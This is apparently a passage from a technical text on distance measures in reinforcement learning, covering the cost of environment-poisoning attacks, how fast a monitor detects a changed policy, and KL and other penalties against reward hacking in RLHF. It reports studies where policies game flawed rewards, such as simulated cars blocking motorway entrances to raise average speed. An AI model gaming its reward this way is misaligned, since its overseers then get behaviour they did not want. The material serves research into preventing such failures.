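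Too large a radius makes the robot avoid good actions. Suppose it can take a detour on which it reliably advances 0.7 cells per step. With a W1 radius of 0.2, the worst average in the aisle is 0.8 cells, so the robot uses the aisle. With a radius of 0.4, the worst average is 0.6, so it takes the detour. The detour is 0.3 cells per step slower than the aisle on a clean floor, and 0.1 slower even on the dusty floor the engineer was worried about. At a W1 radius of 1 cell, or a KL radius of 2.3 nats, the ball includes a robot that never moves, so driving down the aisle looks pointless.

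It makes sense to train with several radii and test each policy under several sizes of change, as Xie and colleagues did. The best training radius rose with the size of the change in the test, but choosing too large a radius did little harm. Without an adversary, training with ρ = 0.5 instead of 0.1 worsened the result by 0.4 months. Under the original model, the loss did not grow steadily with the radius. The harm could be much larger in a task with a safe but unproductive alternative, such as the detour.

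### Pricing an adversary's change

Robust planning assumes an adversarial environment that can differ from the reference model by at most a fixed distance, called the radius. Researchers who study poisoned training environments ask how large a change an attacker needs to make an agent learn a particular policy. The answer depends on how the size of the change is measured.

Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) introduced a penalty based on KL divergence in *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, which concerns teaching rather than attacks. The teacher wants the learner to adopt a policy π\* and can alter the transition kernel but not the rewards. Their example is a parent who fits training wheels to a child's bicycle and gradually raises them.

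The penalty at each stage is the KL rate. This is the long-run KL divergence per step of the learner's current behaviour in the altered environment from the behaviour of π\* in the original one. By the chain rule, the KL rate is the sum of two terms, one for the changes to the environment and one for the learner's remaining departures from π\*. Both terms are measured in nats and averaged over what the learner visits.

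If π\* is the robot's reference policy, the KL divergence from the reference is 0.141 nats per step when the robot follows π\* on the dusty floor, and 0.092 when it uses the faulty controller on a clean floor. By this measure, a teacher who has to spread dust to correct the robot's behaviour would do better not to correct it.

If the agent's normal policy is already π\*, the KL rate is also the information number that determines how fast a monitor can detect the change. At 0.141 nats per step and one false alarm per 10,000 steps, detection takes about 65 steps. If the normal policy is not π\*, the KL rate and the information number can differ, because a monitor compares the agent with its own past behaviour, not with what a teacher or attacker wants.

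Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, instead add up absolute differences. For each state-action pair, the cost is

c(s, a) = C_r |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| + C_p Σ |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)|,

where r̂ and P̂ are the altered rewards and transition kernel, and the weights C_r and C_p set the price of each kind of change. The last sum is twice the total variation distance, so dust costs 0.4 C_p for each pair it affects. The total cost is (Σ c(s, a)^p)^(1/p) for some p ≥ 1. With p = 1 it adds up the costs of all pairs, so dusting 100 cells costs a hundred times as much as dusting one. As p grows, it approaches the largest single cost, and dusting 100 cells costs the same as dusting one.

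Unlike the KL rate, this measure does not depend on how often the agent visits a state, so oiling a ramp that the robot never uses adds nothing to the KL rate but counts in full here. The sum of absolute differences also stays finite when a new outcome appears, unlike the KL rate. The lurch adds only 0.02 C_p per pair, because the measure ignores how far the robot jumps.

#### The least an attacker has to change

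Rakhsha and colleagues prove a lower limit on the cost of making a target policy the best one for an agent that plans in the altered environment:

cost ≥ G (1 − γ + γδα) / (2/C_r + γ span(V)/C_p).

- G is the most that the agent could gain, in the original environment, by departing from the target policy for a single action.
- span(V) is the difference between the highest and lowest state values under the target policy.
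- α is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs.
- δ is the fraction of each original transition probability that the attacker has to leave in place.

The limit applies to every successful attack and every p. It is higher when the target policy is worse for the agent, since G is then larger. It is lower when state values vary widely, because a small change in the transitions can then have a large effect.

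If the size of all changes to the environment is below this limit, an operator can conclude that nobody has made the target policy optimal. In a long aisle, distant cells have no next states in common, so α is 0. With γ = 0.9, both weights equal to 1, a gain G of 2 and a span of 5, the limit is then 0.1 × 2/(2 + 4.5), or about 0.03. A total variation distance of only 0.015 at one state-action pair reaches this limit, and estimating a transition kernel that accurately takes thousands of visits to each pair.

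The true minimum may be much higher than the lower limit. If the attacker can change only the rewards, the lower limit in this example is 0.1, while the upper limit from the same theorem is at least 2. A change larger than the lower limit is therefore not evidence that an attack has succeeded. A smaller change rules out only this kind of harm, and the robot could still lose reward or fall down the stairs while following its old policy.

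## Distance from the reference policy as a limit during training

Engineers also use the distance from a reference policy to limit how far an agent may change during training. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a language model that only continues text into a helpful assistant. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

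The reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those in its training data. Long training against it therefore tends to produce reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores for behaviour that people did not want. The usual defence is to penalise the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

### The KL penalty and its optimal policy

For each prompt x, the policy π is trained to maximise

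average of r(x, y) − β KL(π(· | x)‖π_ref(· | x)),

where y is a response drawn from π, r is the reward model's score, and π_ref is usually the model just before this stage. The weight β is the price of one nat. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, each token costs β times the log-ratio of its two probabilities, and the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response.

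Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state the optimal policy:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, we can solve the formula for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other policy does as well.

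Suppose an engineer wants to reduce wear on the robot's wheels and gives a reward of 1 for "wait" and 0 for "forward", forgetting about deliveries. The reference policy waits with probability 0.1.

| β | Probability of "wait" | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.91, the optimum is the faulty controller from earlier sections. A larger β reduces the damage, but at every finite β the robot still waits more than it used to, because the penalty does not correct the reward.

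According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the statistical reason for the penalty is that it keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained and where the language is known to be reasonable.

### Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-n sampling raises the reward without any training. One draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. This amounts to a new policy, and Beirami and colleagues prove that

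KL(best-of-n‖reference) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats.

The formula comes from ranking responses by their score. If ties are negligible, the percentile u of a single response is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of n percentiles has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, where ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.

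Many earlier papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it is close to the true divergence when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below 1, but can be much too high otherwise. If the robot draws 16 commands and prefers "wait", it waits unless all 16 are "forward", so it waits with probability 0.81 and the divergence is 1.42 nats. As n grows, the formula's value increases without limit, but the robot's true divergence never exceeds 2.30 nats.

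Policies with the same divergence from the reference can also carry very different risks. Suppose the reference gives a harmful response once in a thousand tries. Best-of-16 sampling can raise this rate to at most 1.6%, because at least one of the 16 samples has to be harmful. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could give the harmful response about 36% of the time at the same divergence of 1.84 nats.

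### Preparing for a wrong reward

A KL penalty is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who can change the rewards within certain limits. Brekelmans and colleagues prove this for whole MDPs. They write the penalty's weight as 1/β, which is β in this section. For a single state, the result follows from the Donsker-Varadhan bound in the section on estimating KL.

Let the adversary lower the reward of each action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ(a) raises it, subject to

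Σ π_ref(a) e^(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1.

The policy π then loses Σ π(a) Δ(a) on average. With f = Δ/β, the Donsker-Varadhan bound gives

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ Σ π(a) Δ(a)/β − ln Σ π_ref(a) e^(Δ(a)/β).

The constraint makes the last logarithm zero or negative, so the loss is at most β KL(π‖π_ref). The adversary can cause exactly this loss by choosing Δ(a) = β ln [π(a)/π_ref(a)], which meets the constraint with equality. The penalty therefore equals the worst possible loss, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as maximising the worst-case reward.

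For the robot with β = 0.91, the adversary lowers the reward for waiting by 0.83 and raises the reward for driving by 0.17. Both actions then earn 0.17, so neither is better. With several states, the constraint applies to each state separately.

The constraint lets the adversary cut the reward of an action by at most β ln [1/π_ref(a)]. This limit is 2.1 for waiting and 12.6 for an action that the reference policy takes once in a million steps. The penalty therefore guards against larger overestimates of reward for rarer actions, which is sensible if the reward model has seen few examples of them.

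However, the adversary can't lower one reward without raising another, so the set excludes errors where the reward model overrates only waiting. If the true reward is 0 for both actions, the sum in the constraint is 1.2, and the robot earns 0 instead of the guaranteed 0.17. A larger β covers larger errors but lowers the guaranteed reward.

One can also choose the set of rewards directly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) builds a Wasserstein ambiguity set around the learned reward. For each prompt, the responses' average rewards may change by at most δ in total. A policy's lowest possible reward is then its learned reward minus δ times the probability of its most likely response. This penalises a policy for settling on one response, even if that response is good.

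Training for this worst case reached a peak score of 0.79 on a held-out reward model, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, two standard methods. Wang and colleagues reached 1.43 by minimising the worst-case regret instead, where regret is the gap between the policy and the best policy under the same changed reward.

### KL as a predictor of reward hacking

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell, even while its score from the smaller model kept rising.

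With d = √KL(deployed‖reference), the gold score followed

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the small reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Its form, chosen from data up to about 6 nats, held in a later test up to about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

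For one training method and one reward model, KL can indicate when to stop. It does not work for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL than best-of-n for the same gain. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

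Most results from 2026 indicate that the penalty is a weak remedy for reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored responses without reasoning first. A stronger judge's scores showed similar reward hacking without a penalty and at all four penalty weights tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

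One reason may be that the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the probabilities of a correct answer and an exploit by the same factor if both earn the same reward. If the reference policy produces one exploit for every nine correct answers, the optimal policy therefore does too, whatever the value of β.

Penalizing distance from the reference policy can even do harm when training would otherwise have improved the ratio. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty suppressed a hack. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 ended this suppression and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

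Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026) note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. They propose penalising the size of the reward's gradient instead, which steers training away from narrow peaks where a small change in the policy sharply changes the score. In one of their runs, the gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed. Their method outperformed a KL penalty across their language-model experiments, but their theory doesn't rule out that the reward could also be wrong at broad peaks.

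### KL as a predictor of lost abilities

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The evidence that KL predicts forgetting is stronger, but inconsistent across experiments.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. A curve based on KL(reference‖deployed) on the new task predicted forgetting best, with an R² of 0.96. KL(deployed‖reference) reached 0.93 and total variation 0.80, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved reached at most 0.58.

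They also tested whether reducing KL reduces forgetting. In the digit task, many labellings are correct because any even digit is an acceptable label for an even image. A network trained on the correct labelling closest in KL to the original network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning, which forgot less than one given ordinary training on arbitrary correct labels. For language models with 3 billion parameters, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

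*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL(reference‖deployed) and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would explain 27% of the variation. Some models with a larger KL lost less performance. Each estimate used 100 examples, so noise may account for part of the difference.

A model can also change on old tasks without changing much on the new one. The usual KL penalty covers only the current task's prompts, so it does not penalize changes on other prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore measures KL on the old task's prompts. If scores on that task span a range B, Pinsker's inequality limits the drop in average score to B√(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between distributions over whole responses.

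Even when KL divergence is measured on the right prompts, it gives a useful guarantee only for small changes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most of its fine-tuning runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token of the starting model. At that limit, the total divergence over a response exceeds 2 nats after seven tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then gives no information.

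### Penalising visited states instead of actions

The RLHF penalty compares actions, which can hide a large change in where the agent ends up, as the robot that drifted into its charging bay showed. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether a penalty on the occupancy measure, the record of how often the agent visits each state-action pair, works better. They also replaced KL with the chi-squared divergence,

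χ²(P‖Q) = average of P(x)/Q(x) under P, minus 1.

Chi-squared divergence penalises new behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the lurch to cell 10 has a probability of one in a million under the reference, its KL divergence is 0.082 nats, about half that of the dust. Its chi-squared divergence is 100, compared with 0.45 for the dust.

The reason for choosing chi-squared is a theorem. Suppose the training reward and the true reward have a correlation of c over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Measured in standard deviations under the reference,

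gain in true reward ≥ [gain in training reward − √((1 − c²) χ²)] / c,

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, a gain of 1 in the training reward guarantees a gain of 0.5 in the true one. If χ² rises to 4, the guarantee disappears. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give such a guarantee in general.

They then trained policies on flawed rewards in five environments. In the traffic simulation, for example, the training reward was average speed and the true reward was short journeys. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the motorway's entrances so that traffic already on it could move faster. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) for the best penalty weight.

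| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action | 6.86 |
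| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Penalising occupancy helped most in the glucose simulation, where, as described earlier, slightly smaller insulin doses led to very different glucose levels. The training reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Even with the best penalty weight, penalising action KL left the patient slightly worse off than the reference policy did. The occupancy penalties achieved most of the improvement possible with the true reward.

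The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less, except in the gridworld. For the language model, the difference between the two penalties (0.13) was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty (0.27). The comparison uses the best weight for each penalty, and finding that weight requires the true reward, which an engineer who has only a flawed reward cannot use.

### When no penalty weight works

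A suitable weight may not exist. In June 2026, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* compared three policies in each of four gridworlds. The frozen policy had learned in a safe version of the world and then stopped learning. The hacking policy had trained on the flawed reward, and the good policy on the true one. The paper tested whether any weight λ > 0 on the occupancy distance from the frozen policy would rank the good policy above the other two.

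With J for a policy's flawed reward and D for its distance from the frozen policy, this requires

λ < (J_good − J_frozen) / D_good

and, if the hacking policy is farther away than the good one,

λ > (J_hacking − J_good) / (D_hacking − D_good).

Suppose the frozen reference policy earns a reward of 5, a good policy at distance 1 from it earns 8, and a hacking policy at distance 2 earns 20. If training subtracts λ times the distance from the reward, the good policy scores higher than the frozen one only when λ is below 3, and higher than the hacking one only when λ is above 12, so no value of λ makes the good policy score highest.

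The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. Each row combines a distance with a method for turning learned action values into a random policy. "Softmax" makes actions with higher values more likely, and "5% random" usually takes the best action but occasionally takes a random one.

| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
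|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen cases, no run had a suitable penalty weight. The good policy often has to behave very differently from the frozen one, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the hack also prevents the improvement.

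Laidlaw and colleagues' gridworld was also a tomato-watering task, and their occupancy penalty worked well there. This is consistent with the June result, because the June test only ranked three finished policies, while training with a penalty can find a fourth that is better than the reference without being ideal. The reference policies also differed. The results suggest that an occupancy penalty works best when the reference already behaves roughly as the engineer wants.

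### Treating similar words as close

KL divergence also does not depend on what words mean. Suppose the reference policy describes a picture with "cat" 90% of the time and with "kitten" or "table" 5% of the time each. Moving 0.8 of the probability from "cat" to either "kitten" or "table" gives a KL divergence of 2.19 nats. If "kitten" is 0.2 units from "cat" and "table" is 1 unit away, W1 is 0.16 for the move to "kitten" and 0.8 for the move to "table".

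Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use this idea to replace the KL penalty. Their ground metric is the distance between the reference model's embeddings of two tokens. At each position in a response, the method works as follows:

1. Take the next-token distributions of the policy and the reference. Keep the 128 likeliest tokens from each, plus the token actually drawn, and pool the rest into one dummy outcome.
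2. Look up the distances between these tokens, treating a token as infinitely far from all but its 512 nearest neighbours.
3. Run ten rounds of Sinkhorn's algorithm with ε = 0.01 to find the factor u for each of the policy's tokens.
4. Subtract βε ln u for the drawn token from the reward, and update the policy with PPO as usual.

The quantity ε ln u is the rate at which the smoothed transport cost rises as the policy gives that token more probability. (The paper prints this formula with a minus sign, but its derivation gives a plus.) Because of the shortcuts in the first two steps, each training step takes only 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty.

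Na and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters to summarise posts and hold conversations. GPT-4 then compared this model's responses with those of a model trained with the usual KL penalty. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the responses from Na and colleagues' model.

| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| Chi-squared | 54.0% | 34.4% |
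| KL(reference‖deployed) | 4.0% | 56.4% |
| Total variation | 5.2% | 37.6% |

Only the Wasserstein penalty clearly outperformed KL on both tasks. The chi-squared penalty did much worse than KL in dialogue, which is another reason to doubt that its advantage in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments carries over to language models.

The advantage was smaller for other models, with preference rates of 56.0% for one with 1.8 billion parameters and 53.2% for one with 7 billion. Each rate comes from about 250 comparisons, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points and the 53.2% result could be a tie. The method also depends on its settings. With five rounds of Sinkhorn's algorithm instead of ten, the preference rate for summaries fell to 32.8%, well below the KL penalty's.

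The Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein penalties usually agree, with a correlation of 0.917 during training on summaries. The Wasserstein penalty tracked similarity of meaning somewhat better, but its correlation with a standard measure of similarity was only 0.22 for summaries and 0.17 for dialogue.

These experiments measure response quality, not whether the penalty prevents reward hacking over a long training run. Similar tokens can also have very different consequences. If a language model directs the warehouse robots, the tokens "1" and "9" probably have similar embeddings, since both are digits. A change from "move 1" to "move 9" might receive only a small penalty, even though it sends the robot eight cells too far.
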